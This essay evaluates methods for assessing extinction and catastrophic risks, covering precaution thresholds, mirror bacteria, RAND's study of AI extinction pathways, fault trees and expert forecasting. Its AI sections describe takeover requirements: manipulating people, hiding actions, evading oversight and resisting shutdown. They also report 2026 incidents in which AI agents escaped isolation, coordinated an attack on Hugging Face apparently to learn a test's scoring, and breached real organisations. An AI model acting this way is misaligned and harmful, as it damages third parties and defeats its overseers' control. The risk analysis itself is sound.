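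The criteria in step 4 come from Hansson's earlier work on dangers that nobody can yet specify. Suppose someone proposes releasing a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better and would eventually replace the common earthworm. Tests show that it causes no extra erosion and is no more prone to disease. Refusing would still be reasonable, because the worm is new, could spread without limit and would live in ecosystems that nobody fully understands. Releasing it also involves much more uncertainty than leaving the soil alone. Hansson treats this asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient for taking unknown dangers seriously. The Danish bridge does not meet this condition, since building it and not building it could equally lead to unforeseeable disaster.

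### Looking back before deciding

The last step draws on *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson 2007), which begins with how people react to accidents. Managers of a company responsible for an accident rarely say that it was an acceptable part of a policy that maximised expected value. They usually admit that they should have done more, or blame someone else. Hansson wants people to make decisions in a way that they can still defend when things have gone wrong.

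The decision-maker imagines several futures that could follow each option and looks back at the choice from each one, judging it by what they knew when they made it and by the values they hold now. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building and never has a fire has made no mistake, because a fire was possible. An owner who rejects an expensive sprinkler system and then has a fire may regret it, but the decision may still have been right if a fire was very unlikely and the sprinklers would have used up money needed for other things.

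Nobody can examine every future, so Hansson's rule of thumb is to find, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. If one option is morally acceptable in every future examined, the decision-maker should choose it. Otherwise, let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements, as seen from future v. The decision-maker chooses the option whose highest value of f across the futures examined is lowest. This resembles maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, except that f takes account of how likely each future seemed.

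Hypothetical retrospection works less well for long-run risks than for fire alarms. Nobody would be left to look back on human extinction, so the assessor has to imagine an observer with the same moral standards, which Hansson allows. The method also tends to leave out distant centuries, because effects that far ahead are usually too uncertain to favour one option over another. This keeps the search manageable, but it could lead an assessor to overlook most of what is at stake in a permanent tyranny.

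### A high bar for belief and a low bar for precaution

Once a scenario has survived this screening, we still have to decide how much evidence it needs. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes Carl Sagan, who thought that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters". Sagan wrote this while warning about nuclear winter, so he was not dismissing such predictions. Part of the problem, he thought, was that nobody can test them by experiment, or "at least not more than once".

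The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, seems to take the opposite position. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Sagan and Price both write about what it takes for a danger to be "taken seriously", but the phrase can refer to two decisions that require different standards of evidence. Sagan's standard suits deciding what to believe. Someone who announces that a technology will destroy civilization needs strong evidence, because others cannot easily check the claim and may make large sacrifices if they accept it. For deciding what to investigate or guard against, Price's standard is more suitable. A homeowner can buy a smoke detector without believing that the house will burn down. Similarly, an assessor can report that a catastrophe is very unlikely and recommend spending money to prevent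 it without contradiction.

Price illustrates his principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. The engineers could not have proved that the shuttle would explode, but good evidence that it might was enough reason to wait.

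Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, argues that scientists should consider the consequences of such errors, as everyone else has to. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Doctors and jurors who are equally good at judging evidence could still have good reason to demand different amounts of it.

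### Price's dispute with *Nature*

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. According to Price, the editorial dismissed warnings of existential risk as fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

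Price replies that some of the field's leading scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had raised these concerns, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to reject them so confidently. He accepts that major figures disagree about the danger, but doesn't think both sides have the same burden of proof. Wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to eight billion deaths, so the case for dismissing it has to be exceptionally strong. In his view the editorial was "little short of reckless".

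This is a good argument against the editorial's confidence, but it only partly addresses the complaint about attention. Hansson similarly complains that philosophers working on neuroethics have debated mind reading and remote control through brain implants while neglecting the personality changes that real treatments can cause. Price answers that regulators have to deal with both immediate and long-term risks, and that separating the two wastes effort. But he also accepts that time and money are limited, and a low bar for taking a risk seriously does not settle how much of either the risk should get.

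Price bases a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species on the safety record of commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each new system, to each year or to the technology as a whole. An airliner also carries only a few hundred people, whereas AI of this kind could threaten eight billion. A better limit would take account of the size of the loss and the cost of reducing the risk.

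### A threshold for action

Expected value provides such a threshold. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, c the cost of a precaution and e the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay c and still face an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. The precaution is worth its cost if:

c + (1 − e)pL < pL

Rearranging gives:

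p > c/(eL)

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk that everyone will die. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, the loss L is $8 × 10¹⁵. The threshold probability is then 10⁹/(0.1 × 8 × 10¹⁵), or 1.25 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, L is a tenth as large, so the threshold is ten times higher, at 12.5 in a million.

These figures are illustrative. Valuing each life at $10 million would divide both thresholds by ten. Also counting the people whom extinction would prevent from being born would lower the extinction threshold much further, though some decision theorists distrust conclusions that depend on tiny probabilities of vast losses.

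Something like Sagan's standard applies again when precautions are expensive. Suppose that halting a whole industry would cost $10 trillion and remove half of the risk of extinction. The threshold would be 1 in 400, 2,000 times higher than for the $1 billion precaution, so an assessor would need much better evidence that the risk exceeded it. Research is usually cheaper. A $1 million study with a 1% chance of leading to a measure that removes a tenth of the risk has an e of 0.001. Its threshold is 1.25 in 10 million, leaving aside the cost of the measure.

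The formula needs a separate estimate of p, and such estimates can be very unreliable. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of influenza research starting a global pandemic, and their probabilities differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. With a gap that large, one estimate could be, for example, 1 in 1,000 and the other less than 1 in 10 billion. The $1 billion precaution would clearly be worth buying at the first probability but not at the second.

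Estimates for established technologies can be wrong too. Hansson (2016) notes in *Evaluating the Uncertainties* that an influential 1975 report predicted one case of reactor core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Ten cases actually occurred in about 15,000 years of operation, or one per 1,500 years, which is about 13 times the predicted rate.

Without a trustworthy estimate, an assessor can first calculate the threshold and then ask whether anyone could justify a probability below it. For the particle accelerator, physicists could point to the Earth's long exposure to similar collisions. For a new kind of organism, it may be much harder to justify a probability below one in a million.

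### When the precaution does harm

Precautions can cause deaths as well as cost money. Michael King and his co-authors, whom Hansson quotes, accept that a chemical made in a laboratory might conceivably destroy the ozone layer and all life on Earth, but they think banning chemical synthesis for that reason would be ridiculous. Hansson adds that a ban would end the development of new medicines.

If h is the expected harm from the precaution, measured in the same units as c, the threshold becomes (c + h)/(eL). Suppose the $1 billion precaution delays a drug and 5,000 people are expected to die as a result. At $1 million per life, h is $5 billion, and the threshold rises from 1.25 to 7.5 in a million.

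A precaution could also cause a catastrophe as bad as the one it is supposed to prevent, for example by stopping work on a vaccine that would have contained a pandemic. If the probability of this is q, and there is no other harm, the precaution is worthwhile only if:

p > c/(eL) + q/e

Even if q is one in a million, the threshold rises to 11.25 in a million, nine times the original figure. If q is as large as p, no precaution can pass, because e cannot be greater than 1. This is a numerical version of the test of alternative effects, in which an argument fails if an opposite effect is equally plausible and serious.

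Precautions can also outlast the reasons for them. In July 1974 researchers voluntarily postponed some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference in February 1975 agreed on safeguards, and the experiments resumed. Hansson believes later evidence has shown that this was the right decision, yet some activists still describe genetic modification as largely unknown and potentially disastrous.

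In the early 1980s, countries around the world imposed a lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better testing later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when Hansson was writing in 2020. The bans reduced the number of donors and may have encouraged discrimination. Anyone who recommends a precaution should therefore say what evidence would justify lifting it and take into account the harm of keeping it too long.

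### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known life builds its proteins mainly from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one yet, and in December 2024 Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues argued in *Science* against doing so. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, had 38 authors, some of whom had previously worked towards mirror cells.

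They feared that immune systems, which recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might not control it either. If it escaped, it might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought the ability to build one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended against research aimed at creating one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

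Hansson's procedure starts with possibilities on both sides. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules more slowly than ordinary ones, which makes them promising as drugs, and mirror bacteria might one day produce them cheaply. There are also objections to the warning: a mirror bacterium might find little food because most nutrients have the wrong handedness, and the technology may be too distant to need rules now.

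Adamala and colleagues considered whether a mirror bacterium would struggle to find food, and did not think this would reliably prevent it from spreading. Nobody can settle the matter by studying a mirror bacterium, because none exists. But unlike the polywater scare, the warning is based on a mechanism that fits known biology. The physicists' reassurance also has no counterpart here, since nobody has found evidence that the Earth has ever been exposed to mirror bacteria.

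The warning also passes the two symmetry tests fairly well. The benefit of cheaper drugs is smaller than the possible loss, and chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules without mirror organisms. Mirror bacteria would also add a new way for a disaster to happen, even though ordinary pathogens could cause a pandemic too. They meet all the criteria for seriousness, since they would be new, could spread without an obvious limit and would interfere with ecosystems.

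Hypothetical retrospection favours restraint, at least for complete mirror organisms. If mirror bacteria turned out to be harmless, people could still defend having waited, because they did not know this at the time and had other ways to make many of the drugs. Having built one that escaped would be much harder to defend. The technology is still distant, which makes the decision less urgent but also makes restraint easier, because few projects yet depend on creating a mirror organism.

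Deciding which earlier steps to restrict is harder. Scientists discussed the risks and possible limits at meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and another at the University of Manchester in September. A ban on all mirror-image chemistry would prevent useful medical research and might reduce the danger only slightly more than a ban on complete organisms. In the formula, c and h would rise a lot for a small gain in e. Adamala and colleagues did not propose such a broad ban, and their recommendation includes a condition for lifting the restriction, which the lifetime bans on blood donation lacked. That condition is useful only if researchers can gather evidence about the danger without building the organism.

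## Testing a claim that a technology could cause extinction

According to the 2025 review article *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. A claim that a technology could cause extinction therefore needs evidence that the harm would reach the whole world, that people would fail to stop it, and that no surviving population could persist.

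Published claims can leave much of this open. In October 2026 a commission of *The Lancet*, a medical journal, named 17 major threats to health over the next 75 years. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission thought two of them could end in extinction: nuclear war, through famine after particles in the upper atmosphere blocked sunlight, and the malicious use of AI, particularly to create biological weapons. An editorial in the journal called both unlikely but warned that they would "inflict an apocalypse on humanity" (quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, 2026).

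The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, the years of healthy life that people lose to illness, disability or early death. A health ministry can use this unit to compare a nuclear war with smoking or air pollution. It is much less useful for distinguishing extinction from mass death. If only people now alive count, a famine that killed 7.9 billion of the world's eight billion people would score about 99% as high as one that killed everybody, even though the dispute about extinction is about whether the remaining hundred million would survive.

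In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz repeat an older claim that a gallon of anthrax could end human life on Earth "if suitably distributed". A gallon may well contain enough lethal doses, but distributing them would be difficult. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so it would have to reach each victim separately, including people on remote islands and at polar research stations, and doctors could save some of those infected with antibiotics.

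### Pathways and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki analyse such claims by tracing a causal pathway, the sequence of steps from a technology to the outcome, and looking for barriers that could stop it on the way. For a catastrophe involving AI, the pathway might run as follows:

1. An AI system, or someone using one, starts a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
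4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe strikes civilization as a whole.
6. Whatever might have preserved a surviving population fails too.

Some pathways skip steps or go through several at once, but every step that a claim relies on needs its own evidence. For instance, models of linked networks show how a failure in one can cause failures in another. A power cut might bring down the communications that repair crews need, which would prolong the power cut. These models support step 3, but they don't show that anyone living far from the grid would die.

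Developers can try to give an AI system the right objectives, test it for dangerous abilities, and restrict what it can reach, but none of these barriers works in every case. A person who gets an obedient AI to help with a weapon has bypassed the first barrier, because the system is doing what its user wants. Switching off a system may not stop what it has already set in motion, such as the spread of a pathogen it designed.

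Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and nobody can test the final step by experiment. They suggest measuring narrower quantities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they then stop it. Researchers can measure both on existing systems, although the results may not hold for more capable ones.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the burden of proof on those who expect humanity to survive. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and identify four main barriers that could prevent this: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one of these barriers holds. To illustrate with invented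 figures, if each barrier had a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all four failing would be 6.25% (0.5⁴).

Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these barriers. That depends partly on what counts as significant. Getting the total risk below 1% takes about 68% confidence in each barrier, which sounds modest but must be confidence that the barrier would hold if the earlier ones had already failed.

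Their argument also covers more than extinction, since they count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They deliberately leave aside how AI would destroy humanity, which anyone claiming that AI could kill everyone still has to explain.

### RAND's search for a complete pathway

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate, and left aside whether it would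 try.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that even firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Vermeer adds that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This is a weaker reason, since less ash might still end most farming. To defend its claim about nuclear famine against this analysis, the Lancet commission would have to show why no group anywhere could keep feeding itself.

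The team also doubted that AI could start a nuclear war. According to the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), they thought that safeguards in command systems prevented it "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into nuclear decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. A government could weaken these safeguards with a single decision, whereas the size and spread of the human population would change much more slowly.

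The researchers could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%. If the 800,000 were scattered at random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, who might struggle to find food or a partner. Survivors would have much better prospects if they lived in whole communities that had isolated themselves in time. The team thought that engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone they reached, so the main obstacle to extinction was that someone would still have to get them to the isolated communities.

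In the climate scenario, carbon dioxide alone would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025) and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis. But the researchers could not say what AI would contribute. By Hansson's test of alternative causes, the scenario is a better argument for controlling the gases than for stopping AI.

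In every scenario, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

The last of these is a serious obstacle for present systems, because power stations and data centres would soon stop without staff. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But according to the report, an attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. A small surviving population would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the attack.

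*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that RAND's study omits loss of control, a large part of why many leading AI scientists are worried. The reply says, while calling this speculative, that an AI that had escaped control might manipulate people's beliefs until nobody resisted, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. This suggests how an AI could enlist people and gain control of physical systems, but the reply doesn't explain how the last isolated communities would die.

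The objection is stronger against RAND's confidence that some people would survive. Remoteness protects people well from a disaster that spreads without targeting anyone and then ends, but it would protect them much less from an AI that could run its own factories and keep searching for them for decades. RAND's team recognised that extinction would require this kind of follow-up, so the disagreement is largely about whether an AI will ever be able to do it.

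Some people who fear extinction from AI have trouble saying how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety in September 2026, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, dismisses the scenarios as "sci-fi". A common defence is that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would first have to acquire laboratories, factories or weapons, and an assessor can reasonably ask how it would do so.

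### The AI incidents of 2026

Direct evidence now exists for some of the early steps. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

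| Step in the pathway | Evidence from these incidents |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents act without authorisation | Direct |
| Their actions affect real systems | Direct, for a few organisations |
| The effects spread worldwide | None |
| Intervention fails | Mixed |
| No population survives | None |

The evidence on intervention is mixed because some barriers failed and others held. The agents got past their isolation. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. But Broad and Metz point out that companies can still shut such systems off. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, which is very different from aiming to cause extinction.

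Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack makes the report's conclusion less reassuring about access and oversight, but provides little evidence about whether a system could resist a determined attempt to shut it down.

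Suppose that an assessor had estimated a 20% chance that agents would ever break into outside systems without permission, and a one-in-a-million chance that all the later steps would then follow. The incidents raise the first figure to 100%, so the estimated risk of extinction rises fivefold, from one in five million to one in a million. The estimate still depends almost entirely on the later steps, which the incidents may also give the assessor reason to revise.

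### What past survival can show

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this fact to limit the probability of extinction from natural causes, including causes that nobody has identified. If the probability of extinction is μ each year and never changes, the probability of surviving for T years is:

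(1 − μ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−μT)

If the annual probability of extinction, μ, were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long as our species, so by the same reasoning the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000. Even a rate of 1 in 87,000 adds up to only about 1 in 1,160 over the 75 years that the Lancet commission considered.

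These limits do not apply to new technologies, because people lived without them for nearly all of those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 2.8% annual risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 10% chance of surviving that long. The 81-year record is therefore no stronger evidence against that rate than the 200,000-year record is against a natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year. Yet at 2.8% a year, extinction within the next 75 years would be 88% likely. Surviving 81 years rules out very little, but it gives no reason to believe the 88% figure either, so an assessor needs other evidence, such as RAND's analysis of what the warheads could do. The record is even shorter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

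Survival is also biased evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a history that they survived. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 99.9% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, one planet would escape on average, and its inhabitants might wrongly conclude from their unbroken record of survival that they had always been safe. This is an observation selection effect, and researchers call the gap it leaves in the historical record an "anthropic shadow".

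The Earth's survival of natural particle collisions is weak evidence for physicists' claim that accelerators are safe, because if those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that the risk of such an accident is probably below one in a billion a year.

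Assessors can also look for records that don't depend on human survival. The Moon's craters show how often asteroids strike, regardless of what happened to life on Earth. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors compared their limits with the extinction rates of other mammals, found them consistent, and thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change the result. Near misses can also help. Beard and colleagues cite the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo, who argues that analysts should study them because the historical record contains too few of the rarest events.

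### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

When a catastrophe has no precedent, an assessor can sometimes estimate its probability from those of events that have happened before. A fault tree puts the catastrophe at the top and works down to the failures that would cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins failures that could each cause it alone. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used a fault tree to study how a false alarm could start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

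In a fault tree for an engineered pandemic, the top event might be "no surviving population". An AND gate below it would join worldwide spread, the failure of medical treatment and the failure of isolation. Isolation could fail because an infected person arrived or because supplies ran out, so an OR gate would join those two causes.

If the failures are independent, the assessor multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time then fail together 1% of the time. But suppose that a common cause, such as a power cut, defeats both barriers in 5% of cases. For each barrier still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail in about 5.26% of the remaining cases. The probability that both fail is:

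0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053

The two barriers now fail together about 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as before, although the reliability of each is unchanged.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how assuming that agents act independently can lead an assessor to badly underestimate the chance of a large attack. If each of the 1,200 agents had had a 1% chance of joining, independently of the others, about 12 would have joined. About 700 did, after exchanging thousands of messages.

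A Bayesian network represents such dependencies in a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. In the example, arrows would run from the power cut to both barriers. The assessor can also reason from effects to causes. If the first barrier has failed, the probability of a power cut rises from 5% to 50% (0.05 ÷ 0.10), and the probability that the second barrier has also failed rises from 10% to about 53%.

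Neither method can provide the 5% figure for the common cause, and there may be no good estimate of it for an extinction pathway. Assessors can still look for shared weaknesses. For example, if a hospital network and a disease-surveillance system rely on the same AI model, one fault could disable both.

Dividing a pathway into steps can also mislead. Ten steps with a 50% probability each have a combined probability of about 1 in 1,000, so a sceptic can make almost any scenario look negligible by adding more steps. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened, and later steps are often much more likely once they have. The total risk also includes the probability of reaching the same outcome by other routes.

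### The chance that the argument is wrong

A precise calculation can be wrong because it leaves something out. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then:

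P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose that a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion. It has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is one in ten thousand. The total is:

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the total. A second argument for safety that does not share the first one's assumptions would help much more. If each argument independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about 1.1 in a billion. If they shared an assumption with a 0.05% chance of being false, the total would be about one in 20 million.

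Accounting for the chance that an argument is wrong can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. If an argument puts the risk of extinction at 50% but has a 40% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%, the overall risk is about 30%. The result depends on what the risk would be if the argument failed. That figure is usually a guess, but the calculation makes it explicit.

### Published estimates and their quality

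Beard and colleagues surveyed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the claims concerned the collapse of civilization or another global catastrophe, so a reader cannot treat all of them as estimates of extinction. The survey covered ten methods of producing such figures and rated each on a four-point scale, from Very Low to High, against four criteria:

- rigour, or how well the method uses the limited evidence;
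- uncertainty, or how well it handles and reports what people don't know;
- accessibility, or how easily a small research group can use it;
- utility, or how credible and helpful the results are for policy.

No method was best for every purpose. The "doomsday argument", for example, was highly accessible but rated Very Low on everything else. One version treats the present as a random moment in human history, which gives a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of that history. If humanity is 200,000 years old, there is a 2.5% chance that it has less than about 5,100 years left (200,000 × 0.025 ÷ 0.975). Philosophers have used other versions to argue for a 20% chance of extinction within a century. The argument needs no information about weapons or diseases, which makes it easy to use but uninformative. Beard and colleagues think it may still help people choose a starting probability before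 they consider the evidence.

Methods that use data can produce equally doubtful figures. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the pandemic risk from influenza research differed from Fouchier's by more than seven orders of magnitude. Each estimate was the probability of a laboratory infection multiplied by the probability that biosecurity would then fail. They differed because the researchers interpreted the evidence for each probability differently. Another researcher compared estimates for severe solar storms and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

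Researchers often keep citing weak estimates after better ones appear. Several cite a 2006 working paper for a probability of extinction, although its author never published it and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online. An estimate for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider pessimistic remains popular with people who study existential risk. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for consulting experts. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) also proposes attaching a measure of confidence to each probability, so that readers can tell a carefully tested estimate from a guess.

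Seth Baum published a reply to the survey in 2020 and summarises it in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. His first point is that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. For example, using invented figures, suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and that such a war would have a 20% chance of causing civilization to collapse and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The annual risk is 1 in 500 if collapse counts as an existential catastrophe and 1 in 100,000 if only extinction does. Two assessors who agree on all these figures could therefore publish risk estimates that differ by a factor of 200.

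Baum also noticed that the methods rated well for rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to be the hardest to use, so a small group with little time will be tempted to use the weakest ones. He doubts that every risk needs a number, because people should take an action that reduces a risk and has no downside however small the risk is, and because decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Better surveillance for new diseases, which Vermeer recommends, would help with ordinary outbreaks, so a government could reasonably pay for it without knowing whether the risk of extinction was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

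## Using expert forecasts of extinction

When neither experiments nor the historical record can settle how likely extinction is, assessors often ask experts. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote on social media that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that month that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Formal elicitation methods try to get more information from experts than an interview can.

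### Asking for a probability

Nobody could score an answer to "Will AI destroy humanity?", because the question has no deadline and people disagree about what would count. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large study in 2022, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The population threshold makes the question easier to resolve, but it also includes disasters short of extinction, such as one with 4,000 survivors. Vermeer of RAND thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If an outcome has no agreed test, organisers can name a judge. One tournament question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human labour) exists.

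Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the format of the answer. In a related survey of the public, people who gave the risk as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An employee of the institute, which ran the tournament, replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

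Forecasters should also write down their reasons. Two people who both say 5% may be imagining different disasters, and an assessor who knows what a forecast depends on can tell when new evidence undermines it.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Tournament organisers often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a single event, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose training forecasters in simulated worlds where they can learn to judge probabilities below 1%.

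Each expert should give a forecast before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise the first or most senior speaker can pull the group towards one number, and the organiser will mistake the experts' answers for independent estimates.

### Delphi panels and Cooke's weights

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, adds discussion to independent answers. A facilitator puts a question to experts who don't know who else is on the panel. The experts reply with estimates and reasons, the facilitator circulates a summary, and everyone answers again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment, but they may still drift towards the middle because it looks safe, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the panel is right.

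The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives some experts more weight than others. Organisers add "seed" questions, whose answers they know but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the range, one above it, and nine in each half. Cooke's calibration score measures how closely the results fit that pattern, and his information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is too poor. Even an eminent expert would have little or no influence if their ranges missed eight of the 20 answers.

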